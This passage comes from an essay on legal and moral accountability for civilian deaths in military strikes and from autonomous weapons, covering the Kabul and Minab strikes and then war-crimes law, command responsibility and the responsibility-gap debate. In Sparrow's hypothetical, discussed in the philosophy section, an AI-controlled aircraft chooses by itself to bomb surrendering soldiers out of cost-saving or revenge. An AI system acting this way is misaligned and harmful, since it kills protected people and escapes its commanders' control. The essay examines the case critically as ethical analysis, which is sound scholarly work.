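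General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command, said publicly less than three weeks after the strike that he was fully responsible. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He did find execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but the team missed the child. In December the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished.

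McKenzie's statement resembles Ramos's, but Ramos had personally given the permission. McKenzie led the whole command, while the strike team's commander decided to launch. The Pentagon did not publicly name that officer. A general who accepts responsibility gives the family someone to address, but he may also satisfy the public before anyone has questioned the officer who was watching the video.

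### The staff behind the approver

After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm. Its 2022 plan contained 133 actions and provided for specialist staff and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress then required by law. The staff map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, but they don't approve strikes. Their work gives the approver some of the knowledge that the second condition requires.

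According to the DoD Inspector General, by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. It fully completed none by the deadline that September. Some of the delay had ordinary causes. Commands had trouble hiring people, and the plan's steering committee didn't assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024, more than two years into the programme.

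The rest came after two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme in February 2025. By April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals, but the committee had stopped meeting and commands had lost or reassigned many of the staff. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026) had about 40 people in January 2025 and lost roughly two thirds of them.

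The Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon might no longer comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. He recommended a plan to fix this, but the under secretary for policy didn't accept that one was necessary, so the recommendation remains unresolved. At a House hearing two days after the review's date, Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now". Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Driscoll suggested some of the disruption came from reorganisation. The Intercept reports that the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash".

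Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the Inspector General that cutting the civilian-protection programme reduced readiness and increased the risk to missions and personnel. In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme and that he might partly restore it.

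### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Allam reported that Iranian health officials put the toll above 165, with nearly 100 wounded. In March the US government had not confirmed any figure, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

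The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. United Nations investigators reported in September that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published any findings, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

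Those officials described several missed chances to catch the error. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the site had painted walls and a soccer pitch by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether it would have caught the error.

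A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen, so no autonomous weapon selected the school. AI may have played a role through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan and coordinate attacks. Planners entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The officials said some staff relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this.

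Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. If so, a useful automatic check was probably feasible before the war.

The old database entry could have led to the same strike without any AI. But Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, while the administration wanted more than 1,000 targets hit in a day. Both left less time for someone to look at a picture and notice the soccer pitch. It is still unknown whether Maven's algorithms ranked the school as a target or merely carried the old entry forward.

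The Pentagon has not said who approved the target either. It presumably knows, since investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The public can't tell whether the approver acted like Okafor, who asked a sensible question and got a wrong answer, or like the colonel who didn't open the folder. The public also doesn't know how long the approver had, what images the file contained, or whether anyone estimated the civilian harm.

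By September the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that it would not be released before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but Pentagon officials still described the investigation as ongoing. House Democrats tried and failed to impeach Hegseth in November, according to KPBS's *Acting Navy Secretary hearing offers glimpse of military oversight targets* (2026). In early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had released the report, and no public record that anyone involved had been disciplined.

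## Who can be held liable in law

An army can reprimand an officer for poor judgement, as the US military did after Kunduz. But to convict, a criminal court has to find that the officer committed a defined offence, and for most unlawful attacks the definition includes what the officer intended or knew. The person who approved an autonomous weapon's use may have had only a rough idea of what it would do.

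Suppose Major Joan Pryce approves an autonomous drone to hunt armoured vehicles on a valley road. The form she signs limits the drone to six kilometres of road, two hours and five attacks. According to the attached test report, one attack in twenty hit something other than an armoured vehicle. Forty minutes after launch, the drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills nine civilians.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target in five attacks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The risk to civilians is somewhat lower, because a wrong target might be an abandoned tractor. Several branches of law could apply to Pryce, her superiors or her government, and they treat a known risk of this size very differently.

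### War crimes and the guilty mind

The war crime that best fits the strike on the bus is directing an attack against civilians. Two treaties define it: the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has ratified neither, though it supports many of the Protocol's rules.

A prosecutor must prove both an act and a state of mind. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that the treaties differ on the act. The Protocol requires the attack to kill or seriously injure civilians, while the Statute requires only the attack itself. Pryce's signature is strong evidence of the act, because it shows that she sent the drone, and where and when.

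Her state of mind is harder to prove. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, as published by Public.Law, requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which lawyers generally take to mean near certainty. The Protocol uses the word "wilfully". According to the Red Cross's commentary, this includes recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) but not ordinary carelessness. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed, although some scholars still dispute this reading.

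| Pryce's state of mind when she signed | Guilty under the Rome Statute? | Guilty under Additional Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the drone to hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| She was practically certain that it would | Yes | Yes |
| She knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Probably not | Probably |
| She didn't know, but a careful officer would have | No | No |
| Nobody could have known | No | No |

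Sources disagree on whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of a war crime at the International Criminal Court. Many continental legal systems have a similar category, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a harm and accepts it. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the Court reaffirmed in the Katanga case that Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes both. Bo and colleagues treat the matter as less settled, partly because the Statute's article on war crimes uses the word "intentionally", which may set a different standard. Even so, a prosecutor at the Court who could prove only recklessness would probably lose, though a national court might convict on the same evidence if its law allows it.

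But if Pryce had permitted a hundred attacks, the chance of at least one wrong target would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. A prosecutor could then argue that she was practically certain that a wrong vehicle would be hit, even if she didn't know which one it would be or who would be inside. I doubt this argument would succeed on its own. Any general who runs a long bombing campaign is practically certain that some bombs will kill civilians, and that alone is not a crime. Liability depends on what each attack was aimed at and whether the commander knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

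The papers attached to the approval may matter more than the signature. They would show that Pryce had been given the error rate. If the weapon's manual restricted it to empty desert and she sent it to a road with a bus service, Bo and colleagues say a court could treat this as evidence of intent or knowledge. But she may normally assume that the people who built and tested the drone acted in good faith. If the file also records that she asked about traffic and an officer told her the road was closed, that would help her defence. Failing to ask would breach the duty of precautions, but the treaties don't make that breach a war crime by itself.

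Now suppose Pryce has a video link, sees the bus and does nothing. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* discusses a similar case, in which a weapon set to attack tanks goes after a bus full of civilians. Pryce now knows what is about to happen, but it is unclear whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing one. The countries that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that guilt for a failure to act seems limited to crimes defined by their result. The Protocol requires deaths or injuries, so it fits that limit better than the Statute does. The approval could help the prosecution in another way, since many legal systems require a person who creates a danger to contain it.

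### Heller and Bo on mistaken killings

Critics of autonomous weapons object that nobody could be convicted for many of the weapons' mistakes. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, replied in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that soldiers' mistakes already go unpunished for the same reason.

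In one of Heller's examples, a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he sincerely takes it for an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if he was grossly careless. Neither has a soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot when only a few civilians are nearby, if dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians in ways that no human intended or foresaw. But he argues that this is a reason to ban them only if the resulting gaps in accountability are "larger than the ones that currently exist" with soldiers alone. He expects machines eventually to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, because they don't get tired, frightened or angry.

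Heller also thinks that having so many people work on an autonomous weapon may make it easier to hold someone liable, since one of them may have known about the flaw. He imagines a weapon that kills policemen because it can't tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who activated it didn't know this, but the programmer did, so Heller would convict the programmer of aiding a war crime. This seems too quick, because the Rome Statute requires a person who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a programmer who kept quiet to meet a deadline had a different purpose. It is also unclear what crime the programmer aided if the officer committed none.

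Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague who co-wrote the 2022 study, replied to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She argues that his comparison misdescribes how armies use AI. In her account, they mostly combine it with people, so human and machine errors cause one another. For example, a programmer labels the training pictures badly, the software misidentifies a vehicle, and an officer trusts the result. She adds that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, which makes it hard to say whether machines do better.

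Her description fits decision-support systems best, and her main examples are Lavender and the Gospel, Israeli programs that propose targets to people. Pryce's drone selects the bus with nobody checking, which is much closer to what Heller had in mind. Critics also lack the statistics to show that machines do worse. Heller's comparison of error rates leaves out the number of attacks. If an autonomous weapon halves the error rate but lets an army attack three times as often, there will be 1.5 times as many mistakes.

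Bo's other argument applies regardless of how armies use AI. She agrees that mistakes in war rarely lead to convictions, but she attributes this partly to laws that mainly punish intended harm and to a lack of political will. She writes, "We should not accept this accountability gap as inevitable". Heller could accept this and still say it is a reason to change the law for everyone, with no special rule for machines.

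The difference between the two cases depends largely on the standard of intent. If a court requires intent or near certainty, Heller's comparison works well, and neither Pryce nor the soldier who hit the ambulance would be convicted. If recklessness is enough, Pryce may be easier to convict because she had a written error rate, and there is none for soldiers. Heller treats recklessness as sufficient in the main argument, but acknowledges in a footnote that the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

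Bo expects the law to move towards judging whether people could foresee and understand the risks. But some people would escape liability even under a lower standard. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an earlier article in which she found that even *dolus eventualis* would often be impossible to establish, because working with autonomous systems changes what people understand about the risks. Pryce, for example, might sincerely have believed that the drone's latest update had fixed the problem. Bo also warns against the opposite mistake of blaming whoever was nearest, as happened to pilots after accidents in which automated systems had done much of the flying. When she wrote her reply, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon, so these arguments remain untested.

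### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander can also be criminally responsible for a crime committed by forces under his or her effective command and control, if it resulted from his or her failure to control them properly. The commander must have known about the crime or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and must have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it for investigation.

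Lawyers often suggest command responsibility for autonomous weapons because "should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. That standard applies only to military commanders. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), civilian superiors must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

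Suppose the sergeant operating the drone deliberately moved its boundary to include a village. He committed a crime, and Pryce may be liable if she ignored earlier signs that he would do something like this. Heller points out that prosecutors might not need the sergeant's name. In the Orić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough to show that the criminals belonged to a group under the commander's control.

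But if the sergeant followed the form and the drone mistook the bus for a troop carrier, no subordinate has committed a crime. A few scholars would solve this by treating the machine as the subordinate. Bo and colleagues describe a version by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, in which a commander has effective control of a weapon if she can monitor it constantly, change its instructions and shut it down. She could then be negligent if, for example, she knew of a software update that would make the weapon more accurate and failed to install it.

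Most lawyers reject this, and I think they are right. A drone has no intentions and cannot be punished, while punishing offenders is part of a commander's duty under Article 28. The proposal is also most needed for the attacks a commander can do least to stop, but it would not make her liable for them, because a weapon that has lost its radio link is outside her effective control on this test.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, then recommends it for commanders who deploy one with foreseeable and serious defects. These positions seem inconsistent, but the recommendation makes sense as a change to the law. The present rule requires a crime by a subordinate, and a defect in a weapon isn't one.

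Pryce's approval form is useful evidence against her superiors. If she sent it to her brigade commander, it shows what he knew about the mission. He might be liable if she committed a crime and he did nothing about it, but he can't be guilty under Article 28 if she and everyone else involved are innocent.

### Miller's test for human control

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses command responsibility for a different purpose. Many governments want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what it means. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, proposed in 2021 to define it as the control that commanders need to carry out the duties they already have. A weapon's designers would have to make sure that commanders can do three things:

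1. Understand what it can and can't do, and explain this to their forces.
2. Limit at least where and when it operates.
3. Investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller gives the example of a weapon that hunts tanks and has a slightly higher error rate than a person. Its commander could keep it on stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little traffic, or set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she might also need to mark areas where it may not fire, or have someone supervise it. If supervision is necessary and the enemy jams the link, the weapon should stop attacking.

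This test requires Pryce to choose a time and place in which the weapon's known errors are tolerable, but not to approve each shot. She would clearly fail it if she approved the drone for a road with a regular bus service without checking the timetable. If her superiors gave her a false error rate, Miller would discipline them for failing to train her properly.

Miller accepts that a commander who had taken every reasonable precaution wouldn't be liable if a well-tested weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, but he says this can happen only the first time. The same is true of a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unknown fault. Afterwards the commander must have the incident investigated, and if she keeps using the weapon without an investigation, she could be criminally liable.

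What counts as the first time isn't obvious, though. The drone might mistake a bus for a troop carrier in March and an ambulance for a rocket launcher in April, for unrelated reasons. A hundred drones with the same software could also all make the same mistake on one morning, before anyone has investigated. Miller concedes that investigators may be unable to work out why the software acted as it did. In that case commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

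The strongest objection is that Miller applies a rule about other people's crimes to a machine's mistakes. Even if Pryce ignores three earlier incidents and sends the drone out again, Article 28 requires that someone under her command committed a crime. A prosecutor would do better to charge her directly and use the earlier incidents to show that she knew the risk, though this would raise the dispute over recklessness again. Miller's test therefore seems more useful for deciding whether to approve a weapon than for convicting someone afterwards.

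### Military offences

If Pryce did something wrong, it was probably carelessness, which military law can punish without treating it as a war crime. Under US military law, an officer is guilty of dereliction of duty if she had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect. If regulations required Pryce to check for civilian traffic and she neglected to do so, she could be guilty even if nobody had died.

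US military law also has homicide offences based on negligence. The American court-martial manual, which Bo and colleagues quote, defines simple negligence as a lack of the care a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. Some other countries criminalise certain war crimes when they are committed negligently, and elsewhere a careless officer may face only discipline.

A signed approval can be more useful as evidence here than in a war-crimes trial, provided the form is specific. If it reads "I have read the test report and checked civilian traffic", it is good evidence that Pryce knew her duty, and investigators can find out whether she did what she claimed. If she signed it knowing it was false and intending to deceive, she may also have committed the offence of making a false official statement. If the form reads only "approved", prosecutors will have to prove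 the duty some other way.

She may have a reasonable defence if the drone's controls made its identifications look more reliable than they were, or if her army never taught her what the error rate meant. Bo and colleagues warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, can make negligence hard to prove. Lawyers disagree about whether a user must understand how the software works or only what effects to expect from it in a particular attack. Until armies settle this, officers can't be sure how much they have to learn before signing.

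Military offences have other limits. A charge of dereliction of duty concerns the check that Pryce skipped, so it may seem a poor description of what happened to the nine passengers. Her own armed forces also normally decide whether to charge her, and they may be reluctant if a trial would reveal that senior officers bought a bad weapon or rushed its testing.

### State responsibility and war torts

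A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack without anyone proving a guilty mind. The conduct must be the state's and must break an international obligation. Soldiers are organs of the state, so Pryce's approval makes the conduct easy to attribute. Kuwali writes in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* that the deploying state arguably remains responsible even if a machine carried out the act. Mako's view that a weapon's unpredictable behaviour makes attribution difficult is hard to accept in this case, because an army officer deliberately sent the drone on a military mission.

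It is less clear that the state broke the law, because there may have been no violation if Pryce took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. Bo and colleagues say that governments have yet to clarify which unintended effects of autonomous weapons should make a state responsible. The state may have broken other rules, for example by failing to review the drone's legality before fielding it. If a private software company made the mistake, its conduct usually isn't attributable to the state unless the state directed or controlled it, but the state still had to review what it bought.

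A verdict on Pryce wouldn't settle whether her government is liable. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, as reproduced by Public.Law, the rules on individual guilt don't affect the responsibility of states. Her government could owe reparations even if she were acquitted, and her conviction wouldn't excuse it from paying them.

The passengers' families would still have trouble getting compensation. Under international law the claim normally belongs to their government, which may not want to bring it. If they sue in their own country, the other state may be immune from the courts there. They may also need test data and software that the army has classified, as the Lieber Institute article notes. The US sometimes pays bereaved families voluntarily, without admitting legal liability.

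Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed making states pay for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation. She suggested this in 2016 for serious violations by autonomous weapons, and in 2022 extended it to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks. In a phrase Bo quotes, she says the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap" because it leaves so much unintended harm without a remedy.

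Under such a scheme, the families would have to prove that the state's drone killed their relatives, but not what Pryce thought or that she was careless. The state would also have a financial reason to use more accurate weapons. Five attacks with an error rate of one in twenty hit 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 wrong targets on average. If compensation averaged $2 million per wrong target, a mission like Pryce's would cost the state an expected $500,000, and halving the error rate would save an average of $250,000 per mission.

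Critics could reply that a rich state may treat the payments as part of the cost of the war. No international system exists to make states pay them, and the states most likely to use autonomous weapons have little reason to create one. But the proposal deals with a problem that criminal law can't solve, since the families of the dead need support whether or not anyone committed a crime.

Pryce would not be guilty merely because the state paid compensation or because she signed the approval. Her approval and the attached papers can prove that she sent the drone, what limits she set and what information she had from the test report. If she honestly believed that the drone would attack only armoured vehicles, her approval can't establish the intent or knowledge that a war-crimes conviction requires.

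## The responsibility gap argument, premise by premise

A court may acquit Major Pryce of a war crime because she neither intended nor foresaw the attack on the bus. She may still deserve moral blame for failing to check whether buses used the road. Some philosophers argue that more advanced weapons would sometimes cause wrongful harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, even morally. They call this a responsibility gap.

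### Matthias on machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they control. Matthias uses "control" to mean roughly the knowledge and free choice that make it fair to blame an approver. The manual of an ordinary machine gives its operator control by describing what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

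This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually perform well on average, but it couldn't have predicted this delay. Such lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them.

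He considers the reply that engineers can at least state how often a machine will go wrong. He thinks this doesn't help, because a low error rate doesn't rule out a particular error. That seems to dismiss the reply too quickly. Pryce couldn't have predicted the attack on the bus from her test report, but she did have warning from it of a substantial risk. Similarly, a drunk driver is responsible for running someone over even though he couldn't have known whom he would hit.

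Much of Matthias's argument also concerns machines that keep learning while in use. An army can freeze a weapon's software before a mission and test the version it sends. A frozen neural network may still misclassify a vehicle unlike any it was trained on, and engineers can't simply read what it has learned. But they can measure how often it fails in conditions like those of the mission. Matthias thinks that society can't do without learning machines, and that morality and law will therefore have to deal with the gap.

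### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion for war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers. They have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. There is no targeting error or confusion about orders. The machine has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for the loss of other robots. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues as follows:

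1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The people who designed and programmed the weapon are not responsible for deaths that it chose to cause.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible for them either.
4. The machine can't be responsible.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow uses "autonomous" in a stronger sense than usual. The machine in his example has something like beliefs and values of its own, and revises them from experience. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were morally similar to artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. By that standard, Pryce's drone is also closer to artillery than to Sparrow's machine.

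The argument also works only if its list of candidates for responsibility is complete. Sparrow's list leaves out the officials who license a weapon and the ministers who decide to buy it, and some of his critics think they belong on it.

### Must someone be responsible?

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill enemy soldiers, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. He adds the practical argument that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people who committed them.

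He objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they cause. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason. He doesn't claim that someone must be to blame for every death in war, since accidents happen.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller reply that an army may sometimes use a weapon even though it will cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. They compare the weapon to a bridge. If a seven-ton truck crosses a bridge marked for five tons and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably the inspector is too. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it falls only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good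 elsewhere.

They call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level. For a weapon, it would include how often it may attack civilians by mistake, perhaps once for every hundred combatants. If the engineers met that standard, officials tested the weapon properly and the commander used it within its limits, nobody would be to blame for that one civilian's death. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect even if it was right to sell the drug.

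Drivers choose to cross a bridge, though, and villagers don't choose to live under armed drones. Simpson and Müller therefore ask when it is fair to impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose between policies:

| Policy | Risk of death afterwards | Expected deaths |
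|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G also treats people unequally, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could be like G. One side's soldiers would be out of danger, and the other side's civilians would face a smaller risk than they would from human soldiers. Policy H would be fairer, but they don't think the technology offers anything like it.

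Simpson and Müller therefore require that the risk of unjust death for enemy civilians be both lower than it would be from an all-human force and as low as is technically feasible. The first condition covers all the force's operations, so a lower error rate isn't enough if the army also attacks much more often. Nobody knows how many weapons would meet both conditions. Simpson and Müller expect some to do so where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as underwater or in combat between aircraft. The second condition may be more demanding than they suggest. If having a person check each target would save civilians, an army that left out this check would not seem to have made the risk as low as it could.

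Sparrow could answer that his example isn't a malfunction, because his machine has reasons for killing prisoners, unlike heavy rain that destroys a bridge. Simpson and Müller partly accept this. They suggest that blameless malfunctions occur in machines that pursue goals set by their programmers, and that a machine able to choose its own goals is a different case. So their objection to the first premise is strongest for the weapons that armies already have.

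They also deny that killing by machine is inherently disrespectful. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, they say, and soldiers no longer think of artillery as an insult. This argument is less convincing, because people can also get used to things that are wrong. Sparrow (2016) later made concessions of his own in *Robots and respect*, which sets out an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting, at least in specific settings.

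### The programmers

Sparrow accepts that programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but gives two reasons why they might not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army takes on the responsibility by using it anyway. And a machine that learns may do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

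But parents don't design their children or arm them. Someone chose to let the aircraft in Sparrow's example revise its own values while armed, and someone could presumably have built it never to attack people who were surrendering. If the designers knew that its values might change in dangerous ways, they took a serious risk with other people's lives, even if they couldn't predict when or how. Warning the buyer reduces the designers' responsibility but doesn't remove it entirely.

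This objection doesn't apply to programmers who tested the machine thoroughly and had no reason to expect what it did. The second premise therefore holds only for careful programmers. Sparrow's argument works only if their weapons regularly commit atrocities, and it is doubtful that the programmers could still be called careful after the first few.

### The commander

When artillery shells land off target, the officer who ordered the fire is still responsible, because he knew this might happen. Sparrow agrees that the same would be true of an autonomous weapon if its autonomy meant only that it was unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks the officer would be blamed for a choice he didn't make, and that this becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses.

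The philosopher Seumas Miller (not the army lawyer Matthew Miller) argues in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for unjust harm if they deployed a weapon when they knew, or should have known, that its effects would be unpredictable. His policy note, published in April, says there is no moral gap "even if there is a legal responsibility gap". A longer journal article that October (Seumas Miller, 2025) makes the same case a little more cautiously, saying there is "arguably" no such gap.

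Sparrow's best reply is that intelligent weapons would be like child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own choices, so their commanders don't fully control them, yet they are too young to be responsible for killing. Simpson and Müller agree that sometimes nobody is fully responsible for a killing. When two ten-year-olds murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain in 1993, nobody was fully responsible if the killers' parents couldn't have foreseen it. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers are an example. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, is clearly responsible for the killings they carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give even a permissible task to someone who isn't competent to do it, such as by handing a learner driver the keys and staying at home.

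The example of the learner also shows the limit of this objection. Once she passes her driving test, she becomes responsible for her own driving. If a weapon passes its tests, the commander is no longer negligent in using it, but the weapon doesn't become responsible for what it does. So if a well-tested weapon does something terrible that nobody could have foreseen, neither the commander nor the weapon is to blame.

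In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, the military ethicist Deane Baker draws a different comparison, to the combat assault dogs that special forces send into buildings ahead of their handlers, often with cameras on their bodies. The handler can't control each bite but still has to answer for the dog. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training page made with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, applies Baker's analogy to AI. If the dog "goes rogue", its owner or handler is accountable, and a trainer or previous keeper may share the responsibility if they failed to mention something important. The dog may be put down afterwards, but for public safety rather than as punishment.

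Baker's analogy with animal handlers shows that it makes sense to hold someone answerable for an agent they don't fully control, but it is weaker support for blaming them. A dog owner may have to pay for a bite even if she did nothing wrong, because it seems fairer for her to bear the cost than the victim. A handler also usually knows the animal well and can call it back, whereas a drone operator may be using software she has only just received, in a weapon that is out of radio contact. The analogy therefore supports close control of the weapons and good training for operators at least as much as it supports confidence in the weapons.

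Sparrow asks who is responsible for the killing, while his critics mostly discuss who is responsible for sending the weapon. If the commander was reckless to send it, the distinction hardly matters, because we blame reckless people for the harm that results. If sending it was reasonable, the commander is answerable for that decision but may not be to blame for the deaths. So the third premise fails for commanders who take unjustified risks, but holds for some who are careful and unlucky.

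DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, warns of the opposite mistake. Leaders may use machine outputs as "moral insulation", with confidence scores and validation procedures letting them feel that violence is technically authorised and not their own doing. The chapter argues that the responsibilities of command are inalienable. A commander indeed can't hand over the duty to judge whether to use force. That doesn't show that it is fair to blame her for every result, but it is a good reason to be suspicious when the person who launched the weapon claims that nobody is responsible.

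### The machine

Sparrow argues that a robot can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could fine a robot, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. We would also have to feel that we owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be like this. If they were, their deaths would matter as much as those of human soldiers, so sending them to war in place of humans would no longer spare anyone.

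The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument. One could also object that people hold companies responsible even though a company can't feel pain. But Seumas Miller points out that a company, unlike a robot, consists partly of people whose actions make up what it does. He agrees with Sparrow that machines can't be morally responsible, arguing that they have no consciousness or intentions and can't recognise a moral reason as one.

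If that is right, the surrender case is harder to understand. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent presupposition, because his machine must be enough of an agent to relieve the commander of responsibility but not enough of one to bear it. If the machine has no intentions, it didn't deliberately murder anyone. Its bombing of the prisoners was a dreadful equipment failure, and we should investigate the people who built and used it. If the machine does have intentions and understands what surrender means, it is less obvious that it can't be responsible.

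A ten-year-old can make a real choice without being fully responsible for it, so the middle position is possible. But this doesn't show that an adult escapes responsibility by giving the child a gun. The fourth premise is probably true, at least for existing machines, but the third needs more support.

### Too many people to blame, and a wish to punish

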